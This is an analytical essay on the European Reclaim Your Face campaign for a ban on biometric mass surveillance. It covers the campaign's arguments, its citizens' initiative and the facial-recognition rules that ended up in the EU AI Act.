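# Reclaim Your Face and the case for banning some uses of AI instead of managing their risks

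## 2018 to early 2021: why the campaign asked for bans

Reclaim Your Face is a coalition of European civil-society groups that campaigns for a legal ban on biometric mass surveillance, its term for using people's faces and other bodily features to watch them without specific grounds for suspicion. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels-based network of digital rights organisations, leads the coalition. Twelve groups launched it on 12 November 2020: EDRi, Access Now, Bits of Freedom (the Netherlands), the Hermes Center (Italy), Homo Digitalis (Greece), Iuridicum Remedium (Czechia), the SHARE Foundation (Serbia), Privacy International, ARTICLE 19, the Chaos Computer Club (Germany), the Panoptykon Foundation (Poland) and La Quadrature du Net (France). Campaigners use the term "red line" for a use of AI that the law forbids outright because no safeguard could reconcile it with fundamental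 rights, and this is what they want for biometric mass surveillance.

### What the ban would cover

Facial recognition software turns a picture of a face into a set of numbers, called a template, and measures how closely it resembles other templates. A phone that unlocks when its owner looks at it compares the face in front of it with the one face it has on file. In remote biometric identification (RBI), cameras capture people at a distance, and software compares each face with the many in a database, such as a police watch list. Identification is "real-time" when this happens live and "post" when the operator runs the search later on recorded material. A post search may look for one suspect from a photograph, or it may check every face in an afternoon's footage of a square.

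The campaign opposes biometric mass surveillance, which excludes some uses of facial recognition and includes other kinds of biometric monitoring. EDRi's *Biometric Mass Surveillance* (2020) defines the practice as indiscriminate or arbitrarily targeted processing of biometric data, on a large scale, without the knowledge or control of the people passing by. This excludes unlocking a phone or checking the identity of a particular suspect. It includes a system in the Italian town of Como that watched public spaces for "loitering", and the Belgian police's 2019 trial at Brussels airport, where cameras compared every visitor with a watch list. The airport case is open to dispute, since a police officer might well call a watch list of known suspects targeted. EDRi counts the trial as mass surveillance because the cameras have to process everyone's face to find the few on the list, even if the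 system then discards the rest of the data.

### From a temporary halt to a permanent ban

European law already restricted biometric surveillance. Since May 2018 the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has treated biometric data as sensitive and allowed its processing only in exceptional circumstances. A separate directive covers the police. Jakubowska and Naranjo (2020), in *Ban Biometric Mass Surveillance*, still counted at least 15 European countries that had experimented with biometric surveillance in public spaces by May 2020, often without properly assessing whether it was necessary.

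For a few weeks that year, the European Commission, the EU's executive, considered its own moratorium of three to five years on facial recognition in public spaces. The idea appeared in a draft, obtained by journalists, of the Commission's White Paper on AI, which set out options for a future law. Samsel (2020), in *European Union Contemplates Banning Facial Recognition For Three To Five Years*, citing Reuters, noted that the drafters called a ban a "far-reaching measure" that might stifle the technology. According to The Irish Times' *EU backs away from call for blanket ban on facial recognition tech*, a later draft dropped the moratorium and left each member state to decide on a ban for itself.

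Statewatch's *EU backtracks on plans to ban facial recognition* quotes the response of EDRi's head of policy, Diego Naranjo, on the day the Commission published the final text. Naranjo warned against deploying such systems "without fully understanding their impacts", which is a reason to wait. Three months later, Jakubowska and Naranjo asked for an "immediate and indefinite ban". That request needs a different kind of reason, because an indefinite ban presupposes that safeguards would not work, while a moratorium allows time to find out and can end if they would.

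*Attention EU regulators*, by Chander and Jakubowska, describes an October 2020 position paper in which 14 member states, led by Denmark and including France and Poland, asked the Commission to avoid burdensome requirements and to make "high-risk" AI the exception.

### How the campaign expected to win

The coalition's statements from its first months imply a chain of cause and effect:

1. Name a harmful practice, by finding the cameras and documenting what they do.
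2. Make a ban thinkable, so that politicians debate whether to allow the practice at all and not only how.
3. Show that the public supports a ban.
4. Win the ban in EU law.
5. Set a precedent for the rest of the world.

The campaign drew on local work against specific systems. EDRi's *Campaign “Reclaim Your Face” calls for a Ban on Biometric Mass Surveillance* (2020) describes how the Hermes Center helped to expose the system in Como, which the Italian data protection authority told the city to switch off, and how the SHARE Foundation asked residents of Belgrade to photograph and map the city's new cameras. The campaign also sought public support. Ella Jakubowska, then a policy and campaigns officer at EDRi, said the aim was to "put a public voice in front of our EU leaders", in an interview reproduced in Statewatch's *New campaign demands EU-wide ban on live facial recognition in public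 spaces*. A European Citizens' Initiative, a formal petition to the Commission, followed in 2021. The campaign hoped to set a precedent because of the timing of EU regulation. In a later appeal to lawmakers, Reclaim Your Face called the EU the first region to regulate AI comprehensively.

Each step in this argument can fail independently of the others. People may dislike facial recognition and still not sign a petition. A parliament may adopt a ban for reasons that have little to do with a petition, so a ban would not by itself show that the campaign had worked. ARTICLE 19 (2024), in its study of red lines on AI, warns that permissive regulation can encourage and legitimise the use it regulates. A weak ban could therefore set a precedent for other countries to copy its exceptions.

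### Rights or risks

The dispute about cameras reflected a broader one about how to regulate AI. In the White Paper, the Commission chose a risk-based approach, in which a system's legal duties depend on how likely and how serious its harms seem to be. An AI system would count as high-risk if it was used in a sector where significant risks are likely, such as health care or transport, and the particular use was also risky. A hospital's appointment software would be exempt from the new duties because, despite its sector, its use is not risky enough. A few uses, including remote biometric identification, would count as high-risk in any sector. The campaigners did not consider this a victory, because high-risk uses would still be allowed, on conditions such as good data, record-keeping and human oversight.

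Access Now, a global digital rights organisation and one of the coalition's founders, replied in early 2021 with *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks*. It argued that a company that misjudges its own operational risks suffers the consequences, whereas under the Commission's plan companies would be judging risks to other people's rights, with a commercial interest in finding them small. Access Now also argued that a right holds at any level of risk. For instance, a person's right to see the data held about them does not lapse because an official thinks the processing is harmless.

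These two points justify independent assessment and duties for every system, not just the dangerous few, but they don't justify a ban. Access Now accordingly proposed a mandatory human rights impact assessment for all AI, with the burden of proof on whoever builds or uses it. The case for a ban rests on a further claim, that some uses are inherently incompatible with human rights. Access Now argued that it is misleading to discuss these uses in terms of risk, because doing so suggests that a safeguard could reduce the risk to a tolerable level.

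### The argument for a ban, step by step

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights permits limits on most of the rights it contains, including privacy, data protection and freedom of assembly. Under Article 52(1), a limit must have a basis in law and respect the essence of the right, a core that no public interest can override. It must also be necessary for a legitimate aim and proportionate, meaning that the intrusion is not excessive for what it achieves. A measure that fails any of these conditions is unlawful.

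The campaign also claims that scanning everyone in a public place can never meet them. Jakubowska and Naranjo's main reason is that police normally start by suspecting somebody, while these systems treat every person "as a suspect in a perpetual, omnipotent line-up". People cannot opt out, because the cameras identify them by their faces. If they know they can be identified, they may stay away from a protest, a clinic or a place of worship.

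The campaigners give two arguments for never allowing mass scanning, and they do not always keep them apart. Jakubowska and Naranjo say that it turns people into objects and so violates their dignity. If they are right, there is no need to weigh the harm against any benefit, because the Charter treats dignity as inviolable. More often, the campaigners say that the scanning fails on necessity and proportionality; Chander and Jakubowska call it "fundamentally and inherently disproportionate". But proportionality compares an intrusion with a benefit, so mass scanning is always disproportionate only if no benefit could ever be large enough to justify it.

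The second claim is that safeguards are not enough. A judge's authorisation, a short watch list, quick deletion and a tested algorithm all limit what happens around the scan or after it, but the scan itself still covers everyone. *Ban Biometric Surveillance*, a global open letter from Access Now that EDRi helped to draft, states that no technical or legal safeguard could fully remove the threat. If both claims hold, a ban is the only remedy left.

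Suppose 100,000 people walk through a railway station in a day, including all 10 people on a police watch list. If the software catches all 10 but also wrongly matches 0.1% of passers-by with somebody on the list, it produces about 100 false alerts. Only about 10 alerts in 110 are right, and most of the people officers stop are innocent. If the false-match rate were a hundred times lower, at 0.001%, there would be about 1 false alert and 10 alerts in 11 would be right, but the cameras would still scan all 100,000 faces.

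Accuracy and scale are separate problems, and a better algorithm solves only the first. A case for a ban that rests on errors will weaken if the software improves. ARTICLE 19 reports that civil-society groups have warned against relying on inaccuracy alone for this reason, since greater accuracy would also make these systems better instruments of surveillance. The example doesn't show how much the 100,000 scans matter. If the software deletes each template within a second, a sceptic may find the intrusion slight. The arithmetic is also the same whether the ten people on the list are planning a bombing or have not paid their fines. The campaign has to judge those two cases alike, though most people would not.

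### What critics answer

That difference between bombers and people who dodge fines gives the critics their strongest argument. Courts ordinarily assess the proportionality of one measure at a time, considering its purpose, duration and limits. Under that approach, a two-hour camera search of one station for a kidnapped child, approved by a judge, might pass where a permanent network would fail, but a blanket ban forbids both.

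The campaigners can partly answer this by pointing to what they would still allow. Jakubowska and Naranjo accept targeted identification checks under clear laws, so the police could still identify a suspect they already have in view. That does not help with the child, whom nobody has in view. A better reply is that case-by-case weighing leaves out harms that are hard to measure. Chander and Jakubowska ask how a person who skips a protest because of the cameras would put a figure on the lost freedom. An arrest is a visible benefit with a name and a date, but nobody keeps a record of the people who stayed away from a protest. Another argument is that authorities may not apply the safeguards properly. The law already required a test of necessity and proportionality when the cameras went up in Como and Brussels, and EDRi judged that the test had failed. Where authorities apply a test badly, a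 plain prohibition may protect rights better, even if a perfect judge would occasionally have allowed the use. This is a weaker claim than saying the use is never justified, and it is much easier to defend.

A second criticism is that risk and rights are not rival approaches, because a regulator can put a ban at the top of a risk scale, for harms so grave that no condition suffices, and reach the same law. The campaigners' own language makes this criticism hard to dismiss. Access Now introduces the open letter by calling the potential for abuse "too great" and the consequences "too severe", which is a judgement of risk, although the letter itself argues that these uses threaten people's rights "by design". The two approaches differ in how a ban can be challenged later. A vendor with better software or a minister with stricter safeguards can ask for a use banned as too risky to be moved down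 a tier, but those improvements are irrelevant if the use was banned because it is incompatible with a right.

Access Now held up the GDPR as the model of a rights-based law, although it also includes risk assessments. *Delegated Powers, Political Choices* (Palumbo, 2025) traces the appeal of risk-based thinking in EU digital law to the debates that preceded the GDPR. Access Now acknowledged the assessments but quoted the EU's data protection authorities, who had said during the negotiations that people's rights stand "regardless of the level of the risks". The GDPR's text supports this reasonably well, since higher risks mean more paperwork for companies but do not reduce people's rights. The problem for Access Now is that a rights-based law had not stopped the experiments in Jakubowska and Naranjo's 15 countries, which took place while the GDPR or comparable laws were in force. Chander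 and Jakubowska also complained that authorities were not enforcing the GDPR systematically.

The most thorough dissent comes from Mei and Sag (2025), two scholars at Emory University in the United States. In *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, they reject the premise that EU technology law is about rights. They compare EU and American rules in five fields, from data privacy to misinformation, and conclude that European legislators use rights to manage risk and keep institutions stable. They trace this habit to the continent's long effort to balance rival states. *The Illusory Normativity of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, a version revised that August, describes the function of rights in these laws as managerial.

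The campaigners could accept much of this. Their own complaint was that the Commission put innovation and risk management first and invoked rights for show. They disagree with Mei and Sag about whether the GDPR is another example of this, and about whether the language of rights can bind anybody. Mei and Sag explain why legislators write such laws, but those motives do not bind a court that strikes down a measure under the Charter.

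### What the Strasbourg court decided

In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg had an opportunity to rule on whether facial recognition in public can ever be lawful. Palmiotto and Menendez Gonzalez, in *Facial Recognition Technology, Democracy and Human Rights*, identify the case as the Court's first judgment on whether the technology is compatible with human rights. The Court applies the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty separate from the EU Charter, but the Charter must protect the rights they share at least as strongly as the Convention does.

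*Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), a judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, describes how Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow underground in August 2019 with a life-size cardboard figure of an arrested activist. Police found pictures of the protest on the messaging service Telegram and identified him within two days. A week after the protest they arrested him in the underground, where, he said, officers told him that facial recognition cameras had picked him out. A Russian court fined him about €283 for failing to give notice of a demonstration. Russian law did not require the police to record their use of facial recognition, so Glukhin could not prove that they had used it. The European Court accepted that they had used it on the Telegram images and then live, because the Russian government offered no other explanation.

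The judges found unanimously that Russia had violated his rights to private life and freedom of expression. Some of their reasoning resembled the campaign's arguments. They called the measures "particularly intrusive", warned that using the technology in this way could deter people from protesting, and held that using it against a peaceful protester was incompatible with the values of a democratic society.

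They also wrote that they were not deciding whether facial recognition can in general be justified under the Convention. They accepted that the fight against organised crime and terrorism depends heavily on modern methods of identification. They demanded detailed rules and strong safeguards for the use of facial recognition, with the highest level of justification for live use, which suggests that they thought some uses could meet these requirements.

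*Glukhin* therefore supports strict limits, and something close to a prohibition where the target is a peaceful protester accused of a minor offence. It does not establish that safeguards could never be enough. Cocito (2024) agrees in the paper *Glukhin v. Russia*, finding no precedent in the judgment for a general ban. Cocito adds that the Court's silence may mean that a rights-based prohibition of live facial recognition should be dismissed. That goes too far, since the judges expressly set the general question aside. ARTICLE 19, which had intervened in the case to warn against biometric mass surveillance, praised the judgment as groundbreaking, and its praise was justified as far as the protection of protesters is concerned.

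### The scholarly debate since

By then the EU had nearly finished its own answer, the AI Act of 2024, which combines a short list of prohibited practices with a graded set of duties. The 2021 debate has continued in law journals, where it now concerns the Act and involves some of the same people. In *The Pitfalls of the European Union’s Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking*, published in the *UCLA Law Review*'s online series, Leufer and Hidvegi (2024) argue that the turn away from the GDPR's approach undermines the Act's ability to protect human rights. The article's author notes also list a third contributor, Alessia Zornetta. Leufer and Hidvegi had both helped write Access Now's reply to the Commission, so their article presents the campaigners' case in academic form and is not an independent assessment.

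Others doubt that the Act belongs to either camp. Pavlidis (2026), in *The EU AI Act and the Rights-Based Approach to Technological Governance*, treats fundamental rights as central to the Act's risk-based framework. Vargas and De Gregorio, in *The Transformation of European Risk Regulation* (2026), describe a longer shift in EU risk regulation, from relying on scientific evidence to relying increasingly on constitutional values such as rights and democracy. If they are right, "risk" in EU regulation already means something closer to what Access Now wanted, though when the law treats a right as one factor in an assessment, other factors can still outweigh it. Ebers, in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, instead looks for changes that would make the Act fit a risk-based approach better.

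In 2021, sceptics worried about who would judge the risks of AI, and that worry now looks justified. *The European Union’s AI Act*, a critical survey of the finished law, finds that many key provisions leave critical regulatory tasks largely to AI providers, without adequate oversight or effective means of redress.

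## January 2021 to August 2022: the citizens' initiative as a way to mobilise people

The campaign chose a European Citizens' Initiative (ECI) to show that the public wanted a ban. According to EDRi's *ECI*, corporate lobbyists had been the loudest voices in the debate on facial recognition, and a petition would bring in the people the cameras film. The initiative collected less than 8% of the signatures it needed. The campaign still calls it a success, which is partly justified.

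### How an initiative works

A committee of at least seven EU citizens from seven member states first asks the Commission to register its proposal. The Commission checks whether it has the power to propose such a law, and whether the proposal is abusive or contrary to EU values. The organisers then normally have 12 months to collect one million signatures. They must also reach a national minimum in at least seven countries. Each country's minimum is its number of seats in the European Parliament multiplied by the Parliament's total number of seats. When Reclaim Your Face registered, Germany held 96 of 705 seats, so its minimum was 67,680.

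If the organisers reach these numbers and national authorities verify the signatures, the organisers get a meeting with the Commission and a public hearing in the Parliament. The Commission must then publish a formal reply with its reasons.

The Commission's reply to a citizens' initiative can be a refusal. Brandt (2026) reviews the case law in *From Petition to Policy* and finds that citizens have a right to a hearing but not to a law. In the *Puppinck* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission must engage with an initiative and explain its decision, but remains free not to legislate. The organisers had brought more than 1.7 million signatures against EU funding for research on human embryos and obtained no change in the law.

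### What this one asked for

The organisers submitted a first version in October 2020, but the Commission told them it could not register all of it. They had asked for a recommendation, research and legal action against member states, and an ECI can only request legislation. After they amended the text, the Commission registered it in *Commission Implementing Decision of 7.1.2021* (European Commission, 2021). Wahl (2021) points out in *Commission Admits Initiative against Biometric Mass Surveillance* that registration meant only that the initiative was legally admissible, and that the Commission had not yet analysed its substance.

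The initiative asks the Commission to prohibit biometric mass surveillance by companies as well as public authorities, even on a trial basis. An annex, reproduced in Reclaim Your Face's *Why a European Citizens' Initiative?*, extends the demand to profiling and to publicly accessible spaces online.

The initiative's text is more cautious than the campaign's slogans. It opens with a request that the Commission "strictly regulate" biometric technologies, and it rules out systems only "insofar as they can lead to unnecessary or disproportionate interference" with rights. A police chief could accept that wording and still argue that a particular watch list was proportionate. The annex tries to prevent this with the campaign's disputed claim that indiscriminate use is always disproportionate. The Commission also left open whether a new law would ban biometrics or strictly regulate them, and noted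 that the law's legal basis would depend on which it did.

### The count

The campaign began collecting signatures on 17 February 2021. The Commission extended the original one-year deadline to 1 August 2022 because of the pandemic. On the final day, Reclaim Your Face's *Goodbye ECI, hello AI Act negotiations!* (2022) reported almost 80,000 signatures. The news agency Pressenza (2024) puts the total at 78,092. This count is unverified, since national authorities check signatures only when an initiative has enough of them. Almost 30,000 signatories were German, less than half of the minimum for Germany.

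On 28 February 2021, eleven days after the initiative opened, the counter on Reclaim Your Face's website showed 31,284 signatures, or about 2,800 a day. At that rate, the initiative would have passed one million within a year, but over the remaining 17 months the average was about 90 a day. The coalition most likely reached its members' existing followers in the first two weeks and then struggled to reach anyone else. The campaign estimated that its partner organisations represented more than half a million supporters, so even if every signature came from them, about five in six never signed.

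The form probably discouraged some people from signing. In 18 countries, signatories had to enter a personal identification number, and in the other nine their full address and date of birth. EU law requires these details, but they are awkward for a privacy campaign to request from people who worry about their data.

Homo Digitalis, the coalition's Greek member, later wrote that more than 250,000 people across the EU had signed "our petition". That is over three times the ECI's total, and the group does not explain what it counted, so the figure is not a reliable count of ECI signatures. The group may have added up signatures from separate petitions by partner organisations, but that is a guess.

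### The refusal to advertise

The campaign says it fell short because it refused to buy targeted advertising on social media, where platforms use personal data to decide who sees an advertisement. According to its closing statement, only 6 of the 90 ECIs ever started had reached a million signatures, and all 6 had used such advertising.

It offers no evidence for this. An earlier guide for supporters, EDRi's *Who, What, Why?*, says instead that "most other ECIs" advertise in this way. If EDRi is right, the campaign's argument is weaker, because most ECIs fail. Advertising might still be necessary for success, but it would not explain why some ECIs succeed and others fail.

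A later initiative suggests that money for advertising is not essential. The European Citizens' Initiative Forum's *Shades of success* (2025) describes how students from Lyon, with no funding, sought a ban on "conversion therapies", which aim to change people's sexual orientation or gender identity. After 11 months they had 250,000 signatures. Six days before the deadline, the Belgian singer Angèle shared their link, and they finished with 1.25 million. Reclaim Your Face could also have sought celebrities' support without paying anyone to profile their fans, but it would have needed the same luck, and its subject was harder to explain in one post.

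Geography may have mattered as much as advertising. *The European Citizens' Initiative* (2019), a study of how these campaigns mobilise people, argues that the procedure favours campaigns centred in at least one populous country over Europe-wide activism. Reclaim Your Face had only one large base, in Germany, and even there it was far short of the minimum number of signatures.

The refusal was still the right decision for this campaign. A coalition that objects to profiling people in the street could hardly pay a company to profile them online, and its opponents would have noticed if it had. But the refusal also limited the campaign's influence on politicians. EDRi had told supporters that signatures from a particular country could sway undecided members of the European Parliament (MEPs) and the national officials who negotiate in the Council. Outside Germany, the final count averaged fewer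 than 2,000 signatures per member state, probably too few to put much pressure on most undecided politicians.

### The coalition it built

Diego Naranjo, one of the initiative's two official representatives, told the European Citizens' Initiative Forum in 2025, "Our goal was not the ECI itself. The ECI was the tool." If so, it is fairer to judge the initiative by its other results.

The coalition grew from 12 organisations at its launch to 39 when signature collection opened, and to 76 from 20 member states by the end. The newcomers included football supporters, a trade union federation, and groups working for Roma and Sinti and for LGBTQ+ people, so digital rights specialists were no longer the only ones asking for a ban. The initiative declared about €47,000 in funding up to August 2021, nearly all from EDRi. *Democracy at stake* (2017), a study of ECIs and civil society, had predicted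 that the procedure could encourage such cross-border networks. It also suggested that they might bypass the established groups in Brussels, but a Brussels-based network led this coalition.

The campaign also trained more than 80 volunteers in the subject, in the data protection rules for ECIs and in talking to strangers. Once the pandemic allowed it, they collected signatures on paper in five countries. Reclaim Your Face's counter showed 70,864 signatures on 2 May 2022. The last three months added only about 7,000 from all sources, even with street collections in Athens, Prague and several Italian cities. The volunteers' conversations may have been worth more than the signatures, but nobody measured their effect.

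The initiative also gave the coalition a reason to ask for meetings with lawmakers. The coalition never got the guaranteed meeting and hearing, because those require a million signatures. It instead used its officially registered demand and the number of signatures it had to press lawmakers, including in an open letter written in the name of "over 70,000 EU citizens". The campaign believes that this pressure helped get a ban into the AI Act.

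### Results at home

The campaign's closing statement also lists a series of national victories, but signatures had little to do with them. EDRi's *ReclaimYourFace activates the public and civil society to ban biometric mass surveillance* (2021) already reported "several wins" three weeks before anyone could sign. The victories are better evidence of what the member organisations could do by themselves.

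Karlsruhe, in south-west Germany, is the best documented case. In November 2020 the news site Netzpolitik.org revealed that the city wanted to test a system that would analyse pixelated camera images of a central square for conspicuous behaviour. Staff at EnBW, an energy company, would watch for alerts. The local chapter of the Chaos Computer Club filed four freedom of information requests. In EDRi's *New win against biometric mass surveillance in Germany* (2021), the club reports that no data protection authority had reviewed the system, although some news articles had implied otherwise. The club also disputed that pixelation made people anonymous, because anyone close to the camera might still be identifiable. It sent its objections to the councillors the day before the city council voted.

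The council split 23 to 23 on 18 May 2021, and a tie meant rejection. According to the minutes, Stadt Karlsruhe's *Niederschrift 25. Plenarsitzung des Gemeinderates* (2021), the Green councillor Bischoff cited the club's argument that technology cannot simply solve social problems. Bimmerle, of the Left party, complained that the state's data protection commissioner had no documents on the system, which is close to what the club had found. The club may have tipped the vote, since changing one councillor's mind was enough, but many of the 23 opponents had reasons of their own. The liberal FDP wanted more police officers instead, and a small local group did not want to spend money on a feeling of safety. Bauer, another Green, had opposed the project from the start.

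The fines against Clearview AI are the result most directly linked to the campaigners' actions. Clearview is an American company that built a face search engine from photographs on the internet. In May 2021, Hermes Center, Homo Digitalis, Privacy International and the Austrian group noyb filed complaints against it with regulators in five countries. According to the campaign, the Italian authority fined Clearview €20 million in March 2022, and the Greek authority fined it the same amount that July in response to Homo Digitalis's complaint. Regulators can open such cases themselves, so they might have fined Clearview without the complaints, though later. The fines are also slightly awkward for a campaign that wants a new law, because regulators imposed them under existing law.

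In September 2021, the Serbian authorities withdrew a draft law that would have legalised biometric video surveillance. By then the SHARE Foundation had been fighting the Belgrade cameras for two and a half years, longer than Reclaim Your Face had existed. The campaign attributes the withdrawal to "international pressure", so foreign governments and institutions may deserve some of the credit. The ECI deserves little credit, since Serbia is outside the EU and its citizens could not sign.

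It is harder to say who brought about Italy's moratorium on facial recognition in public spaces. Reclaim Your Face's review of 2021 says that campaigners "helped to catalyse" it. The closing statement credits the data protection authority, but the Italian parliament passed the moratorium in December 2021. The authority had rejected a live facial recognition system that the police had acquired in April of that year. The Hermes Center's work on the cameras in Como probably helped to make the subject political, but the authority's objection would have pushed lawmakers in the same direction even without a campaign.

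In Portugal, the government proposed a law on video surveillance and facial recognition. D3, the coalition's Portuguese member group, led the opposition, and the coalition wrote to the main parties. The campaign reports that the proposal was then dropped but does not say why. Resistance in parliament or from the national regulator could explain the outcome equally as well as the campaign's efforts.

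### "Most politically powerful ECI ever"

The campaign makes its boldest claim for the initiative in its closing statement, which quotes an insider at the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, calling it the "most politically powerful ECI ever". The review of 2021 had said "perhaps the most politically powerful" without giving a source. The European Citizens' Initiative Forum's *The initiatives that did not reach the 1 million signature threshold* keeps the "perhaps", but it cites the campaign's own website. All three versions may therefore come from one unnamed person, whose "perhaps" the campaign dropped.

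The claim was also premature. In August 2022 the AI Act was still under negotiation, so Reclaim Your Face could not point to any EU law that had changed. Right2Water, an earlier initiative that did reach a million signatures, asked the EU to recognise a human right to water. Brandt recounts that the Commission formally declined, but legislators excluded water services from a directive on public concessions, and a 2020 directive on drinking water invoked the initiative.

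It is unclear whether an initiative can have that kind of influence without a million signatures. Brandt's study of the ten initiatives that had passed the signature threshold by September 2025 gives some reason to think so, because timing mattered more than the number of signatures. Right2Water got its result because a relevant law was already under negotiation. Minority SafePack, an initiative on minority rights, had a million signatures and the Parliament's support, but the Commission rejected all nine of its proposals in January 2021, the same month it registered Reclaim Your Face. Reclaim Your Face was very well timed, because an AI law was on its way. But all ten initiatives in Brandt's study had at least a million signatures, and one with 78,000 may not get the same attention.

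The Forum's examples of failed initiatives that had influence are not conclusive, since they rest largely on what the organisers themselves believe. One is a 2012 petition against mobile roaming charges, which the EU abolished for consumers in 2017 after years of pressure from many sides. The 2019 study of mobilisation is more useful. It found that a campaign can have important effects apart from policy change, often unintended ones, including a renewed focus on national politics. This fits Reclaim Your Face fairly well, since the campaign set out to petition Brussels but its clearest results by the summer of 2022 came from a city council and two national regulators.

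## April 2021 to 2024: what the AI Act banned, and how much the campaign influenced it

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, nine weeks after Reclaim Your Face began collecting signatures. The proposal already banned some live facial recognition by the police, and the law that the EU adopted three years later does too, with similar exceptions. The campaign probably helped to put a ban on the agenda. The Parliament's version of the law came close to the full ban that the campaign wanted, but negotiators dropped most of it from the final text.

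### One rule in four texts

Article 5 of the Act lists prohibited practices. Its rule on remote biometric identification changed at each stage:

| Text | Live identification in public places | Exceptions for live use | Post identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | Ban on police use only | Victims, imminent threats, suspects in listed offences with a maximum sentence of at least three years | High-risk, no ban |
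| Council, December 2022 | Ban on police use only | As above, plus threats to infrastructure or health, and other offences carrying at least five years | High-risk, no ban |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Ban on all use | None | Ban, except for court-approved searches after a serious crime |
| Final Act, 2024 | Ban on police use only | Victims and missing people, imminent threats, suspects in listed offences with a maximum sentence of at least four years | High-risk, no ban |

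The Commission's version left companies and most public bodies outside the ban. *FR in EC Draft Regulation* (2021) collects its passages on facial recognition. *AI Act proposal* (Gross, 2021), a Commission presentation to national officials, lists the ban alongside three other prohibited practices: subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable groups and social scoring by public authorities. Ni Loideain (2021), a legal scholar, concluded that the proposal did not really ban live facial recognition by the police.

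The member states' governments, negotiating in the Council, kept the ban in principle but widened the exceptions. Biometric Update's *Rights group says EU biometric surveillance still under debate* reports that they also stopped counting border control areas as publicly accessible, so the ban would not apply there. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, pointed out that none of the Act would apply where a member state invoked national security.

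The Parliament, by contrast, backed the ban in the position it adopted on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions. According to the Parliament's official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, that vote covered the whole text, so it does not measure support for the ban. A better sign is that the centre-right European People's Party tried and failed to add exceptions for terrorist attacks and missing people, as Biometric Update's *EU Parliament approves AI Act amid heated biometrics debates* reports. MEPs also added bans on collecting facial images indiscriminately from the internet, on sorting people by sensitive characteristics, and on some predictive policing and emotion recognition.

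The three institutions settled the text in December 2023, in closed negotiations known as a trilogue. *EU reaches agreement on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a campaign partner, reports that the talks lasted more than 36 hours, the first 22 without a break. After a night without sleep, it says, the Council's presidency pressed the Parliament to accept concessions on policing and national security that preparatory meetings had not discussed. ECNL had reason to be angry about the outcome, but Alexandra Geese, a Green MEP who took part in the negotiations, made a similar complaint. She said in Computer Weekly's *EU’s AI Act fails to protect the rule of law* that the Council had watered down the bans in the final stages, and even after the last trilogue. The European Parliament nevertheless approved the result in March 2024 by 523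 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions.

### What the police may do under the final Act

Article 5, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces in full, bans real-time identification by the police in publicly accessible places unless it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- a targeted search for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
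- finding or identifying a suspect in one of the serious offences listed in an annex, if the maximum sentence is at least four years

When police want to search a city's stations for an abducted child, the exception to the ban applies only if their country has already passed a law allowing such searches. The police must have assessed the system's impact on fundamental rights and registered the system in an EU database. They then need approval from a court, or an independent authority with binding powers, which may agree only if the search is necessary and proportionate, with limits on its duration, area and targets. In an emergency, officers can start at once and request approval within 24 hours, but if it is refused they must stop and delete the data. They may not base a decision that harms someone on the software's output alone. They must also report each use to two national authorities.

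The ban is narrow in other ways. García Majado observes in *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* that it covers only the use of these systems, whereas most of Article 5 also forbids selling them or putting them into service. A city can therefore buy and install live facial recognition before anyone may lawfully use it for policing. García Majado also questions why the ban covers only policing. The Act's preamble justifies the ban partly by the feeling of constant surveillance, which a private company's cameras could also create. Other laws, including the GDPR, still restrict such a company.

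The Act classifies post identification, which uses recorded footage, as high-risk rather than prohibiting it, because lawmakers thought live use was more dangerous. According to the preamble, live identification has an immediate impact and leaves little opportunity to check or correct a match. An officer who receives an alert on a station platform may stop someone within seconds, without the time a detective reviewing yesterday's footage would have to check the match.

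The European Commission's *Article 26* accordingly sets looser rules for post identification. Police who search footage for a suspect must request approval beforehand or within 48 hours. They need no approval to identify a potential suspect for the first time if they rely on verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. The search can concern any criminal offence, however minor, but the Act forbids untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat or a missing person. An amendment postponed these duties until 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*.

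Extra time to check a match reduces errors, but it does not protect people whom the software identifies correctly, such as Nikolay Glukhin, a protester identified by Moscow police. EDRi's *Joint civil society recommendations for an EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) therefore defined identification in public spaces by where the cameras capture people, so a search that a detective runs at a police station a week later would still count.

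### The dispute over the exceptions

Governments argue that in some situations only a live search will work. Recorded footage shows where a kidnapper was an hour ago, which may be too late for the victim. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 33* explains that lawmakers allowed the police to use the technology only in narrowly defined situations where a substantial public interest outweighs the risks. The four-year threshold is meant to exclude minor offences. The recital adds that an attack on critical infrastructure can also endanger lives, for instance by cutting off basic supplies.

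A 2021 Council of the EU paper on AI and internal security acknowledged that some uses of AI interfere with fundamental rights and may cause harm. But García Majado notes that AI can also protect rights, including when it is used for public safety, so more prohibition does not necessarily mean better protection. On this view, a full ban also harms people, such as a missing child whom the police could have found. Margrethe Vestager, then the Commission's executive vice-president, told the BBC after the Parliament's vote that she wanted strict limits, with live use allowed only in specific cases such as terrorism or missing children. The legal scholar Gikay likewise concludes, in *Is it necessary for the EU to prohibit the real-time use*, that a complete ban is not the right solution.

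The governments can also defend the exceptions as democratic, because each parliament decides whether to allow live identification and may set stricter rules than the Act. Where a parliament allows it, a judge or independent authority examines each request. A full EU ban would take that choice away from countries that have suffered terrorist attacks and want the tool.

The campaign again answers that safeguards do not stop the cameras from scanning everyone. That remains true under Article 5, although the article allows live identification only to confirm the identity of a "specifically targeted individual". Amnesty International's *EU*, a statement on the December deal, argues that no safeguards can prevent the resulting harm, and cites Amnesty's research in New York, the Occupied Palestinian Territories and Hyderabad. Those cases are evidence of what facial recognition does under different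 laws, so they cannot show that the EU's combination of court approval, time limits and deletion would fail.

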